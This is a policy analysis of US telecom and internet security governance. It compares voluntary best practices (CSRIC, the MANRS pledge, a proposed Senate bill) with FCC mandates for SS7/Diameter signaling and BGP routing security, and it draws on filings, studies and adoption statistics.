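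The U.S. Senate's *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* would create a working group in the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The group would have to meet within 120 days of the bill becoming law and produce voluntary best practices within 18 months. It would review the practices every two years and after major incidents, and report to Congress each year. Carriers could choose to have an independent assessor certify that they had adopted and maintained the practices.

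This timetable fits poorly with the argument that voluntary practices adapt faster than rules. If the bill became law at the start of 2027, the practices could arrive as late as mid-2028, nearly four years after the public learned of Salt Typhoon, whereas the FCC issued its ruling within a few months.

The working group would resemble CSRIC in having federal supervision, public notice of meetings and many members from industry, but it would differ in several important ways.

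| | CSRIC | Proposed working group |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | FCC, which regulates carriers | NTIA, which advises on telecom policy |
| Who leads | People the FCC chairman appoints | The head of NTIA and someone the non-federal members elect |
| How drafters decide | Working groups seek consensus | Majority vote, unless the group's bylaws say otherwise |
| New members | The FCC chairman chooses | Existing members vote on replacements |
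| Checking adoption | None | Optional certification by an independent assessor |

Majority voting could prevent a single reluctant company from delaying or weakening a practice, as happened under consensus with the council's signaling report. The group would also include members from intelligence and security agencies, including the NSA, and members could see classified information about current threats. But existing members would have a large say in who replaces them. The non-federal seats are for carriers, suppliers, software companies, state and local networks, independent experts and academics, and none are specifically for consumer or privacy groups.

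The bill's conflict-of-interest rule would also bar members from discussions or votes from which they or their employers would "directly and materially benefit", and the group would have to remove anyone who broke it. Almost any security practice affects a carrier's costs, so carriers would have to sit out much of the work unless the group applied the rule so loosely that it excluded hardly anyone.

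Certification is the bill's main improvement on the 2015 assurances because an assessor could look at a carrier's routers, whereas in a confidential meeting the FCC would hear the carrier's own account. But certification is optional, so the carriers most likely to apply are those that already have good security. The others could still endanger them, since the hackers in CISA's advisory used trusted connections to move between networks.

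### Does the bill protect carriers from lawsuits?

News reports about the bill's introduction, including those by Starks and The Record, described the certification but didn't mention any legal protection. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, mentioned the legal protection in November. According to EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, the bill would limit companies' liability and states' power to take action against them. Butler thinks this is especially dangerous now because new AI systems are finding security flaws much faster than before. EPIC opposes the bill, so its description deserves some caution until a court or a neutral lawyer has interpreted the clause.

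Legal protection could be worth granting. If it were limited to certified carriers, it would give carriers a reason to seek certification, for which the bill otherwise offers little beyond a better reputation. Whether the public benefited would depend on how strict the assessors were.

In an invented example, a breach would cost a carrier $50 million, including $20 million from lawsuits and state penalties. Good security, at $1.2 million a year, would halve the 4 percent yearly chance of a breach. Certification would spare the carrier the $20 million, and a lax assessor would certify it for $100,000 worth of paperwork that does nothing to stop hackers.

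| What the carrier does | Expected breach losses per year | Cost of measures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2 million | None | $2 million |
| Adopts good security, with no legal protection available | $1 million | $1.2 million | $2.2 million |
| Adopts good security and gets certified | $600,000 | $1.2 million | $1.8 million |
| Gets certified by a lax assessor | $1.2 million | $100,000 | $1.3 million |

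Without legal protection, the carrier does nothing, because good security costs more than it saves. With protection and a strict assessor, it adopts good security and saves $200,000 a year. But if a lax assessor is available, the carrier does best by buying a certificate from that assessor, and the chance of a breach stays at 4 percent. Its customers are then worse off than before, because they face the same risk and can no longer recover their losses.

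The choice of assessors could therefore matter more than the wording of the practices. The bill would have the working group write the criteria for assessors and set up procedures for recommending them, including safeguards against conflicts of interest. Carriers would have seats on that group and would probably prefer assessors who are easy to satisfy. Federal members could resist this only if they had enough votes.

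The bill has since become part of a wider dispute between the parties. On 18 November 2026, Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee approved it while Democrats boycotted the meeting (Johnson, 2026, *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills*). It was one of twelve bills the committee advanced that day (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Republican News*). Democrats will control the Senate from January, and the bill will have to start again if it hasn't passed both chambers by the end of the current Congress. Warner's sponsorship could help it survive, but Johnson describes its fate as uncertain.

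At the same meeting, Republicans advanced the FCC nomination of Danielle Thumann Severs, formerly Carr's senior counsel. If the Senate confirms her, Republicans will have a three-to-one majority on the commission, so carriers have little reason to expect it to revive the 2025 ruling soon.

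## Were the recommendations on signaling security carried out?

American carriers have probably carried out much of what the FCC's councils recommended on signaling security, but no published test shows how well their defences work. In April 2024 the largest mobile carriers told the FCC that they had detected no tracking of phones in the United States through SS7 or Diameter since 2018. Three days later, an official at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, told the FCC that he had seen reports of several cases of such tracking.

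### Why phone networks trust one another

When an American turns on her phone in Paris, the French network has to check with her carrier that she has an account, and her carrier has to learn where to send her calls. The two networks exchange this information in messages, using the SS7 protocol on 2G and 3G and the Diameter protocol on 4G. Networks have traditionally accepted these messages without checking that they are genuine.

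CSRIC's *Legacy Systems Risk Reductions* (2017) explains that SS7 began among a small, closed group of carriers that had good reason to trust one another. EFF, a digital rights group, says SS7's designers included neither encryption nor authentication, a check on who sent a message.

The group then grew much larger. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 and similar laws abroad opened networks to new competitors, and by 2017 about 800 mobile operators exchanged roaming messages. Many other companies rent access from an operator. One dishonest or badly protected company can therefore send messages that networks in other countries will accept as genuine.

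Someone who abuses this trust may be able to locate a phone, listen to its calls, or read and divert its texts. Banks and other companies send login codes by text, so a diverted message can also cost a customer money. In 2017 the carrier O2-Telefonica confirmed that criminals had used SS7 to drain German bank accounts, according to IT Brew's *CISA official warns US telecom networks are vulnerable to spying*.

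Newer networks reduce the danger but don't remove it. Diameter is harder to attack in some ways, but researchers had demonstrated similar attacks on it by 2017. EFF points out that most carriers stay connected to SS7 for international roaming even after they shut down their own 2G and 3G networks.

### What the councils recommended, and how the FCC followed up

| Date | Recommendation or FCC action | Public evidence of what carriers did |
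|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | CSRIC V recommends monitoring and filtering SS7 messages | The council reports that major carriers are already installing defences |
| March 2018 | CSRIC VI makes recommendations on Diameter | FCC staff later ask mobile carriers about them |
| July 2020 | The FCC announces progress on Diameter and urges carriers to finish | "Most providers" have finished or started |
| 2023 | The FCC makes further security recommendations | None after a year, according to a former FCC official |
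| March 2024 | The FCC asks for comment on SS7 and Diameter | Carriers report no tracking since 2018; a CISA official disagrees |

The CSRIC V working group made nine recommendations to industry. The most important was to monitor and filter messages at the points where other networks connect. Experts told the group that the vast majority of known SS7 threats relied on ten kinds of message, which carriers could reject with four kinds of defence. Attackers would probably adapt, but the council could have turned this short, specific list into a standard for every carrier.

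Six of the nine recommendations ask industry to "continue" something, such as filtering messages or taking part in standards meetings. A carrier could follow these without changing anything. None of the nine has a deadline or a way to measure progress. The council endorsed technical guidelines from GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, but at the time only GSMA members could read the main ones. There is a security reason to keep filtering rules from attackers, but the restriction also meant that customers and journalists couldn't look up what a carrier was supposed to be doing.

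CSRIC also recommended that carriers assess the security of their signaling equipment from time to time, using their own staff or an outside firm. It didn't ask them to report the results to the FCC. Its only advice to the FCC was to have future councils study Diameter, other signaling systems and "circles of trust", in which networks that meet certain security standards would treat one another's messages differently from those from other networks.

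CSRIC VI took up Diameter the next year. It expected Diameter to have weaknesses similar to those of SS7, but thought attackers would probably need more time to exploit them because carriers had adopted it fairly recently. That may have been too optimistic. Commsrisk's *US Claims Progress with Tightening Diameter Security* reports that AdaptiveMobile Security had announced the month before that it had identified real attacks on Diameter. That announcement also calls for some caution, because AdaptiveMobile sells network protection and has an interest in finding attacks.

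### The claim of "widespread adoption"

In July 2020 FCC chairman Ajit Pai commended the carriers that had carried out the Diameter recommendations and urged the rest to finish. Lisa Fowlkes, who ran the FCC's public safety bureau, used the phrase "widespread adoption." Her staff had contacted mobile carriers and found that most had completed the measures or were working on them.

This was better evidence than the FCC had for most of the reliability practices, because staff had asked carriers about specific measures. But Fowlkes combined finished work with work that carriers had only begun. Her statement would still have been true if one of ten carriers had finished and five others had started. She didn't name carriers or give figures, and her staff seem to have relied on what the carriers told them.

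In 2024 David Simpson, who had run the bureau when CSRIC V was studying SS7, complained that a year after the FCC's latest recommendations, nobody knew whether the voluntary approach was "even making a dent" (Inside Cybersecurity, *FCC reviews comments on 'SS7' security implementation*, 2024).

### What the carriers and the CISA official told the FCC

On 27 March 2024, a month after Senator Ron Wyden wrote to President Biden about the problem, the FCC asked for public comment on signaling security. It asked whether anyone had obtained customers' locations without permission since 2018, whether US carriers had let foreign companies use their network addresses (which identify equipment on the signaling network), and how it could be more confident that the carriers' defences worked. The formal document was a request for comment, although The Record's *FCC to probe ‘grave’ weaknesses in phone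 network infrastructure* describes the FCC as demanding examples of breaches.

EPIC's *Reply Comment* (2024) quotes the main answers:

- Verizon and T-Mobile were unaware of any such incidents since 2018.
- AT&T had given the FCC confidential information about known threats and its plans to deal with them, and Verizon had also shared confidential information in October 2022.
- T-Mobile argued that carriers "should not be required to disclose internal and third party security audits".
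- CTIA, the mobile carriers' trade association, said the council's safeguards were in place wherever carriers still used the two protocols. It opposed compulsory audits because they would complicate an "existing patchwork" of requirements.

CTIA also told the FCC that AT&T, T-Mobile, UScellular and Verizon had "not detected such incidents on their networks" since 2018. According to 404 Media, "such incidents" referred specifically to tracking the location of people inside the United States.

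Kevin Briggs, CISA's senior adviser on telecommunications, gave a very different account. He had been one of the four DHS members of the CSRIC V working group. According to EFF, his filing described reports from 2022 of one person tracked in the United States in March and three more in April, and of several thousand suspicious SS7 messages in May. He also wrote that he had seen reliable information that US carriers had leased network addresses to foreign entities. He wrote of other reports that calls and texts had been monitored, spyware had been delivered, and foreign countries had tried to influence American voters by text message. CISA said he wasn't acting in an official capacity.

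The filings conflict less than they seem to. The carriers' statement covers four companies, and the people Briggs described may have been customers of another carrier. The statement also covers only the attacks those companies detected, and a carrier with weak monitoring detects very few. If two carriers each received 1,000 hostile messages a year, and one detected and blocked 900 while the other detected and blocked only 100, the second would report far fewer attacks to the FCC despite letting through nine times as many.

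Briggs's evidence is also limited, because he was describing reports he had read, and the public can't see who the victims were or which carriers served them. Other researchers have found something similar, though. EFF quotes 2023 work by Gary Miller and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, who observed millions of requests from networks in Saudi Arabia for the locations of Saudi users travelling in the United States. The requests continued for months, several times an hour for each user. This kind of tracking is hard to filter because home networks also request travellers' locations for legitimate reasons. The Saudi requests also don't show how often Americans are tracked on their own networks.

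### The study that CISA withheld

In June 2022, independent experts completed a 111-page study for CISA on the security of US telephone networks. They concluded that the networks had "major structural vulnerabilities" and that attackers could easily compromise them from anywhere in the world. According to Reuters, they called the situation "perilous and untenable" and warned that international connections could give attackers "trusted" access. In a passage quoted in EPIC's *Politico*, they said the largest threat to subscribers' security was the combination of illegally obtained data and hostile access to US networks.

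The study deals mainly with SS7 but also covers Diameter. The experts recommended greater regulation, according to Briggs, who helped commission the study. Wyden, whose staff had read it, said the experts had called for an overhaul that could have strengthened the networks.

The public waited more than four years to read the study. CISA let Wyden's staff see it at the agency's office in the autumn of 2023 but refused to publish it, although it wasn't classified. EPIC requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act in March 2024. CISA sent its final response that November (CISA, 2024), but EPIC had to sue to get the study.

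Congress also pressed for the study's release. In July 2025 the Senate unanimously passed a bill that would have required CISA's parent department to publish it, but the House still hadn't voted on the bill that November, according to MeriTalk. Wyden also blocked the confirmation of CISA's proposed director. CISA then promised to release the study, as SC Media's *CISA to release federal telco infrastructure vulnerability report* notes, but gave no date. Three months later, Wyden and Warner (2025) complained that CISA still hadn't released it. EPIC published a redacted copy on 19 November 2026.

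CISA had argued in court that the study contained privileged information. According to Claims Journal's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, the agency also said it hadn't adopted the recommendations because the experts made technical claims without "the supporting information necessary to verify" them. If the claims lacked support, CISA was right not to base new rules on them alone. But the agency had commissioned the study and had four years to ask the experts for their data or arrange a test. Publishing the study would also have let other specialists check it.

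A CISA spokesperson declined to comment after the release. CTIA replied that the study contained no new findings affecting network security, that 4G and 5G networks don't use SS7, and that best practices and investment in newer networks had already dealt with the weakness. CTIA is right about 4G and 5G, but that doesn't answer the experts' concerns about Diameter or the continued use of SS7 for roaming.

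Wyden claimed that earlier publication would have given Congress time to pass mandatory standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks, but this is doubtful. Two former officials told Bloomberg that the hackers didn't get into the networks through SS7, although one said they had used it for some early reconnaissance. A broad security law might have helped, but a rule on signaling filters alone probably wouldn't have kept the hackers out.

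The critics' evidence is also less independent than it first appears. Briggs sat on the 2017 working group, helped commission the 2022 study and wrote the 2024 filing. Wyden's public warnings rely partly on that study. The three documents therefore shouldn't count as entirely separate confirmations, although other people wrote the study and the overlap doesn't make Briggs wrong.

### Which claims can outsiders check?

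The American carriers' account is plausible. They have strong technical staff, have been installing filters since at least 2017, and are moving customers to newer networks. They attribute most of the remaining risk to foreign partners and old equipment abroad, which they don't control. For example, the 2017 working group decided against encrypting the older mobile signaling messages between networks because most of the world's operators aren't bound by US practices, so the effort would be very large and the benefit small.

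EPIC and EFF object that nobody outside the carriers can tell whether the carriers' filters work, though neither disputes that the filters exist. EFF wants carriers to submit their audits to the FCC and CISA. EPIC wants the FCC to do its own audits and require reporting.

| Claim | Who could check it? |
|---|---|
| 4G and 5G networks don't use SS7 (CTIA) | Anyone with technical knowledge, because the standards are public |
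| Most carriers had adopted the Diameter measures or started to by 2020 (FCC) | The FCC, which could publish its count |
| Four carriers detected no location tracking after 2018 (CTIA) | An auditor with access to their records, but only for attacks their systems could recognise |
| Carriers' filters stop hostile messages (the carriers) | An independent tester, with the carriers' permission |
| Carriers leased network addresses to foreign entities (Briggs) | The FCC, if it obtained the leases |
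| Attackers tracked four people in early 2022 (Briggs) | CISA, and possibly the carriers involved |
| Attackers could readily compromise US networks in 2022 (the CISA study) | Specialists, in part, since the public copy is redacted |

Some tests evidently exist. In April 2023 Wyden wrote that AT&T had obtained independent audits of FirstNet, the network it runs for police, firefighters and other emergency workers, but wouldn't share them with CISA, the National Security Agency or Congress. A CISA official had told Wyden's staff that they lacked confidence in the network because they had seen no audits of it. The Washington Times' *Phone network for military, first responders potentially vulnerable to foreign hackers* reports that AT&T declined to comment. The public body responsible for FirstNet said the network's security went well beyond standard commercial measures and that it did its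 own reviews.

The risk of helping attackers is a much stronger reason to keep an audit from the public than from the FCC, which already receives confidential outage reports. The FCC could collect the audits confidentially too and publish only totals, such as how many carriers had stopped at least 95 percent of test messages. CTIA's concern about overlapping requirements would matter more if the FCC ordered new audits than if it asked for copies of existing ones.

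The FCC also has a better legal basis for regulating signaling security than for regulating cybersecurity in general. EPIC points to the Communications Act's ban on unjust and unreasonable practices and to carriers' duty to protect customer information. Both apply to ordinary telephone service.

### Why voluntary action is especially weak here

Customers noticed the 1991 signaling failures because they lost service, but a phone keeps working when someone uses SS7 to track it. EPIC contrasts this tracking with SIM swapping, in which a criminal moves a victim's number to another device and the victim loses service. A person may never find out that a spy has diverted their texts, and EFF notes that customers currently have no way to detect such abuse.

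A carrier therefore loses almost nothing when an attack succeeds, so under the earlier incentive model even a cheap precaution may cost more than it saves. The attacks also don't appear in the FCC's outage reports, because they cause no outage.

Filtering too much, however, causes problems that carriers notice immediately. Nearly all SS7 traffic is legitimate, and a filter that blocks the wrong message can leave a traveller without service. Because that traveller will complain and a customer whose location has leaked probably won't, carriers have a reason to set their filters loosely, even if their engineers take the threat seriously.

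CSRIC recognised part of the problem in 2017, when it warned that without evidence of real abuse, security staff would find it "impossible" to justify spending on defences and companies would treat the threats as "theoretical and academic". It wanted carriers to share more information about attacks, perhaps through a third party such as CTIA that could protect carriers from punishment. This would help carriers that already monitor their networks well, but a carrier must pay for monitoring before it has any evidence to share.

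Fraud is a partial exception because banks or customers eventually notice missing money, and carriers lose money to some kinds of fraud themselves. GSMA's members already share fraud alerts, and by 2017 at least one operator had also reported an intercepted text message to the association. Voluntary cooperation should work better against fraud than against spying, which victims usually can't detect.

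Government agencies could make up for this by publishing what they know, but they also depend on carriers' goodwill. Briggs said his superiors at CISA blocked the 2022 study because its criticism of the industry and call for more regulation would damage the agency's relationship with carriers. CISA gave different reasons in court. Briggs has since lost his job there in the 2025 federal staff cuts, so his account may not be impartial. If he is right, CISA withheld evidence that the voluntary approach was failing, partly to protect the cooperation that approach depends on.

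## How far did voluntary measures go in securing internet routing?

Outsiders can see much of what networks do to protect internet routing, though they can't test a carrier's signaling filters without its permission. The main safeguard for routing is a system of signed records stating which network may announce which addresses. By May 2022, these records covered about 35 percent of the address space in use under IPv4, the older and still very common address format. They covered 58 percent of the space held by members of an industry pledge and 30 percent of the space held by everyone else. It is much less clear how much of that difference the pledge caused.

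### How one network can take another's traffic

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Each uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and they pass the announcement on to their own neighbours. BGP has no way to check that an announcement is true, so a false one spreads just like a true one. Traffic that follows a false announcement may be lost or detour through a network that can spy on it.

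The best-known case dates from February 2008, when Pakistan's main telephone company tried to block YouTube inside the country. It announced some of YouTube's addresses as its own, and the announcement spread abroad. For about two hours, networks in much of the world sent requests for YouTube to Pakistan, where they went unanswered.

CSRIC's *Secure BGP Deployment* (2013) estimated that large false announcements, each affecting many networks, spread worldwide once or twice a month and lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. Smaller ones are harder to count, because a network can have a good reason to let someone else announce its addresses, such as hiring a security company to absorb an attack. Researchers found 4,000 suspicious changes in 2009, but some were probably legitimate.

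Internet providers already had a partial defence. A provider knows which addresses its customers hold, so it can reject anything else they announce, but it can't easily check an announcement that began several networks away. Public registries of routes have existed since 1995, but many of their entries are out of date, and some registries can't verify who wrote them. Even checking a customer can take guesswork. In CSRIC's example, a provider has to work out whether "ABC Corp" in the address records is its customer Acme Beer Company.

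### Signing records and checking them

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) replaces this guesswork with signatures that a computer can verify. The holder of a block of addresses signs a record naming the network that may announce it. The regional registry that allocated the addresses vouches for the holder. Other networks download these records and sort the announcements they receive into three groups:

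- valid, if the announcement matches a signed record;
- invalid, if there is a record for those addresses but the announcement conflicts with it;
- unknown, if nobody has signed a record for those addresses.

Each network decides what to do with an invalid announcement. It can alert its staff, use the route only as a last resort, or reject it.

Suppose a bank announces its block of 1,024 addresses, and a careless hosting company announces 256 of them as its own. Routers follow the announcement for the smaller block because it is more specific, so a carrier that receives both would normally send traffic for those 256 addresses to the hosting company.

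| Has the bank signed? | Does the carrier reject invalid announcements? | How the false announcement looks | Where traffic for the 256 addresses goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | The carrier doesn't check | Hosting company |
| No | Yes | Unknown | Hosting company |
| Yes | No | The carrier doesn't check | Hosting company |
| Yes | Yes | Invalid | Bank |

The bank is safe only if it signs and the carrier checks. The bank gains little by signing if few carriers check, and carriers have little to check if few holders sign. The carrier also has less reason to act than the bank. Du, Testart and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mind Your MANRS* that a false route more often harms a provider's customer than the provider itself.

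A mistake in a record can also disconnect the network that the record was meant to protect. Du and colleagues found an Indonesian provider that had been announcing two address blocks since May 2019, although the signed records authorized no network to announce them. They suspected that the provider had set up its records wrongly. Every network that rejects invalid announcements would have dropped the provider's genuine routes to those blocks.

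RPKI checks only where a route begins. An attacker can still pretend to be one step away from the rightful network, and a network can still cause a route leak by passing on genuine routes that it should have kept to itself. In one such leak, on 12 June 2015, a Malaysian provider's misconfiguration caused problems for hundreds of thousands of destinations, including Facebook and Amazon, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*. Checking RPKI's signed records would have done little to prevent it, because the leaked routes still began at the right networks.

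### CSRIC recommends a cautious start

In August 2011, the FCC asked CSRIC III to study routing. The agency wanted a framework that internet providers could opt into, and hoped they would adopt it in a "market-driven, cost-effective manner". The working group had 32 members, mostly from carriers and their suppliers, but a Princeton professor co-chaired it and another academic sat on it. The later group on signaling had no academics.

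An interim report, CSRIC (2012), concentrated on the risks of RPKI itself. The final report in March 2013 made four main recommendations:

1. Networks should keep their registry entries accurate and begin signing records.
2. They should introduce checking in stages, starting by using the records as one clue among several. They should reject invalid routes automatically only once they were highly confident in the data.
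3. The organisations running RPKI should help networks find errors, expiring certificates and suspicious changes.
4. The routing community should track how many networks take part and whether this stops false routes from spreading.

The advice on checking was reasonable, because the North American registry had opened its first operational RPKI service only in 2012. It was also very undemanding, since the group deliberately set no deadlines and said each network should decide "whether and how" to use the records. Even so, Level 3, a participant in the group and one of the largest carriers of internet traffic, did not agree with "the balance of recommendations".

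The fourth recommendation was better than anything CSRIC later proposed for signaling security, because it included measuring both adoption and results. The signed records are public, so researchers could do this without surveying carriers. By the time CSRIC returned to routing in its *Report on Best Practices and Recommendations to Mitigate Security Risks* (2019), much of the work was being done under an international pledge.

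### The MANRS pledge

A group of network operators started the Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS) in 2014. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, hosted it. Members elect a steering committee and held the first election in November 2021, according to MANRS (2023).

An internet provider that joins MANRS promises to filter false announcements from its customers, keep its contact details up to date, and register the routes it announces. Contact details matter because engineers in different countries usually stop a false route by finding one another through email, chat or mailing lists. MANRS also recommends, but doesn't require, that providers block traffic with forged sender addresses. It has separate programmes for cloud companies, internet exchange points and equipment makers.

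These promises are much easier to check than most best practices. A provider must register at least 90 percent of the routes it announces, and a cloud company must register all of them. But an entry in one of the older registries is enough, so a member can keep its promise without cryptographically signing any records.

MANRS doesn't rigorously enforce its members' promises. In 2019 the Internet Society launched a website that rates how well operators comply. The Register's *Mind your MANRS* (2019) described this as naming and shaming. But three years later, Du and colleagues found that the society published only combined figures and told each member about its own failures in a private monthly report. When the researchers contacted six large organisations that had fallen short, five replied. Three had read the reports but wanted more practical information, and two didn't know the reports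 existed. Two of the five quickly found the cause of their problems and fixed them.

### Do members behave better?

Du and colleagues made the first independent study of whether members keep the main promises. Using public records of routes, they compared networks that were members on 1 May 2022 with non-members of similar size. They classed a network as small if it had at most two customer networks and as large if it had more than 180.

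| Measure | Members | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Address space covered by signed records | 58% | 30% |
| Small networks with valid records for every route they announced | 61% (264 of 433) | 25% (16,492 of 66,735) |
| Medium networks, same measure | 41% (129 of 311) | 24% (1,044 of 4,395) |
| Large networks, same measure | 13% (3 of 24) | 6% (5 of 85) |
| Medium networks that passed on no invalid routes | 91% (283 of 310) | 92% (4,072 of 4,405) |
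| Large networks that passed on no invalid routes | 46% (11 of 24) | 36% (31 of 86) |

Members were clearly better at signing, but the evidence that they were better at filtering is weaker. Medium-sized members did no better than other networks. The gap among large networks, 46 to 36 percent, could easily be due to chance because only 24 of them were members. But the share of invalid routes passed on by the worst large member was 1.1 percent, compared with 6.4 percent for the worst large non-member.

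The study also found that about 34 percent of valid routes and 36 percent of unknown ones tended to run through members rather than other networks, but only 14 percent of invalid ones did. This is better evidence that members, taken together, block more false routes. An earlier experiment in *Withdrawing the BGP Re-Routing Curtain* (2018) similarly suggested that the 120 or so members at the time filtered more tightly than other networks.

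The study found that over 83 percent of members fully kept the promise to filter their customers' announcements, but this figure includes hundreds of networks that had passed on no routes and so had nothing to filter. Among the 435 members that did pass on customers' routes, 301 (69 percent) fully kept the promise. None of the 24 large members did, although only 2.5 percent of the routes a typical one let through were bad. *Studying Conformance of MANRS Members* (Du 2023) later found that 85 percent of members met both the filtering and registration requirements in November 2022.

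MANRS members have done less well at blocking forged sender addresses. Du and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found no evidence that members were more likely than other networks to block them. *Martians Among Us* (2025) found 6,922 networks that in 2023 let through traffic with addresses that should never appear on the public internet. These included 359 MANRS members, 124 of which were already known not to follow the advice on forged addresses. Members made up about 5 percent of these networks, but only about 1 percent of all networks the year before. The comparison is a little unfair to members, because larger networks carry more traffic and are more likely to turn up in such measurements. Still, it suggests that members take an optional recommendation less seriously than a promise, particularly when most of the benefit goes to other networks.

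### Did the pledge cause the difference?

Companies choose whether to join, and one that already signs its records can join with little extra work. Du and colleagues attribute much of the rise in members' signing after 2020 to the new programme for cloud companies, which brought in Amazon and Cloudflare. If a company that has signed for 80 of its 100 addresses joins a group that has signed for 30 of its 100, the group's rate rises from 30 to 55 percent without anyone signing anything new.

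About 30 percent of member organisations hadn't enrolled all their networks. Eight organisations announced addresses only from networks they hadn't enrolled, so their membership covered none of the routes they used.

Even if the pledge caused the whole gap between members and others, its direct effect on the internet was small. If members had signed their address space at the same rate as everyone else, the worldwide rate would have been 30 percent instead of 35. The pledge may have helped in ways this estimate leaves out, for example by training engineers at companies that never joined. But most of the signed address space belonged to non-members.

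### What outsiders can and can't measure

The signing rate also depends on what researchers count. In Du and colleagues' data, signed records covered 35 percent of address space, but only about 25 percent of networks had valid records for everything they announced. One large company can change the first figure substantially but hardly affects the second. Both figures have probably risen since 2022, because signing was growing quickly. NIST's public RPKI Monitor, one of the sources listed in *SoK* (2024), a survey of RPKI security research, tracks signing.

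Filtering is much harder to see, because networks don't publish which routes they reject. Du and colleagues summarise several methods researchers have tried.

| Year | Method | Networks found rejecting invalid routes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sending out test announcements | 3 |
| 2018 | Comparing replies from networks to valid and invalid addresses | 616 |
| 2020 | Tracking web requests | 7 large carriers of other networks' traffic |
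| 2021 | Test announcements, with tracing of the paths taken | 10, with high confidence |
| 2022 | Similar tests on a larger scale, with statistical inference | 3,107, not confirmed |

The drop from 616 to 10 filtering networks in three years reflects differences in what the methods can detect and how much proof they require, not a real decline. A network may appear to be filtering only because another network upstream has already dropped the false route. *Towards a Rigorous Methodology for Measuring Adoption of RPKI Route Validation* (2017), which describes the earliest of these tests, warns that ordinary traffic management combined with careless records can also look like filtering. All three networks it identified confirmed that they were filtering, but checking with each network is slow. None of these counts reliably measures adoption across the whole internet.

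### The FCC moves towards a mandate

In February 2022 the FCC opened an inquiry into routing security and asked, among other things, whether the government should have a role. Commissioner Geoffrey Starks met with a group of the largest American internet providers that year, he recalled in *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* (2024).

The internet's engineering community objected before the FCC published a proposal. A draft of the agency's 2024 broadband order implied that it meant to regulate routing. Writing for the Internet Society, Morris and Polk (2024) warned in *The US FCC Signals a Dangerous New Course on BGP Security* that such regulation could have a "catastrophic impact on the Internet" in the United States and abroad. The society and the Global Cyber Alliance, a nonprofit security group, wrote to the commissioners' staff on 17 April. A message to a mailing list for routing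 engineers, *FCC* (2024), repeated the warning and encouraged others to comment.

The Internet Society knew the subject well, though it also had a stake in the voluntary alternative. Its worry is reasonable if the rule forces networks to reject invalid routes before the records are accurate. A clerical error could then disconnect networks like the Indonesian provider's, and a rule for American carriers would affect foreign networks whose traffic they carry.

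The proposal that the FCC adopted unanimously on 6 June 2024 was much milder, as Caritj, Banoun and Kim (2024) explain. It would require every broadband provider to write a confidential plan for routing security. According to Hogan Lovells, a law firm, each plan would have to cover:

- what the provider had done, and would do, to sign and maintain its records;
- how far it checked announcements where its network met those of customers and other carriers;
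- its goals and timetable.

The FCC (2024) also proposed that nine of the largest providers file data every quarter, and asked for comments by 17 July. The proposal set no date by which anyone would have to sign or reject anything. "Catastrophic" is therefore hard to justify as a description of it, although Morris and Polk wrote before they could read it. A firmer rule could have followed, and the plans would still have taken up small providers' time.

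The proposal had some support elsewhere in the government. In July the Commerce Department's telecom agency, NTIA (2024), discussed narrow reporting duties as a way to address low rates of signing among some large broadband providers. Quarterly reports on signing would have added little, since anyone can already look up signed records. Reports on filtering would have been more useful, because outsiders measure filtering poorly.

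The FCC's routing proposal relied mainly on the agency's 2024 classification of broadband for its legal basis, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Reporting and Other Obligations To Secure Routing of Internet Traffic* (2024). A court struck down that classification in January 2025. As of late 2026, the FCC appears to have neither adopted the proposal nor formally withdrawn it. The FCC (2025) expressed a preference for targeted security rules when it reversed its ruling on carriers' cybersecurity. A short rule on signing routes would fit that preference, but the agency has little power over home broadband without the 2024 classification.

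### Why did signing increase?

The public data show when signing increased and who signed, but not why. Easier technology probably helped. By 2013 all five regional registries offered to run the system for networks, so small ones didn't need their own equipment. But that service existed for years before signing by members rose sharply. Du and colleagues report that cost, complexity and legal terms continued to deter networks. Holders of addresses allocated before the registries existed face extra obstacles.

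Decisions by large cloud companies explain more of the timing. Researchers reported in 2017 that big hosting and content companies were reluctant to sign. Within a few years, Amazon, Cloudflare and other large members of the cloud programme had together registered more than 1,700 address blocks. These companies lose business when a false route cuts off their services, so they have a stronger reason to sign than a provider whose customers suffer most of the harm.

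Early filtering also made signing more worthwhile, since a signed record like the bank's did nothing until the carrier began to check it. The Amsterdam internet exchange started rejecting invalid routes by default in October 2017, and AT&T announced in February 2019 that it was dropping invalid routes received from networks it exchanged traffic with. The AT&T engineer who made the announcement had served on CSRIC's working group six years earlier. The group's advice may have influenced AT&T, but the company could have made the same decision without it. Filtering by large carriers increased between 2018 and 2020, which fits the tipping effect Heal and Kunreuther described, in which a few early adopters make it worthwhile for others to follow.

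Federal pressure can't explain most of the growth up to May 2022, because the FCC had opened its inquiry only three months before. That pressure may have mattered more afterwards. Researchers could test this by comparing how quickly the nine providers named in the 2024 proposal and similar companies abroad signed their routes before and after each step the FCC took. If the nine sped up when the FCC proposed quarterly reports and slowed down after the court's decision, the threat of a rule probably had an effect. NTIA's comments suggest that the inquiry alone hadn't been enough, since some large providers were still signing few of their routes more than two years after it began.

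## Is there a workable arrangement between voluntary practice and direct mandates?

A regulator can require a company to write its own rules and then punish it for breaking them. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed this as a middle way between trusting companies and imposing detailed government rules. American electricity companies have worked under a version of it since 2006. The FCC has tried several parts of this approach on telephone carriers but has rarely combined them.

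### Who writes the rules, who approves them and who checks

Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, started from the problem that governments can't afford enough inspectors. At one drug factory he visited in Australia, three inspectors from the American parent company came unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, with advance warning. The company's inspectors also tended to be better trained and knew where colleagues might hide problems.

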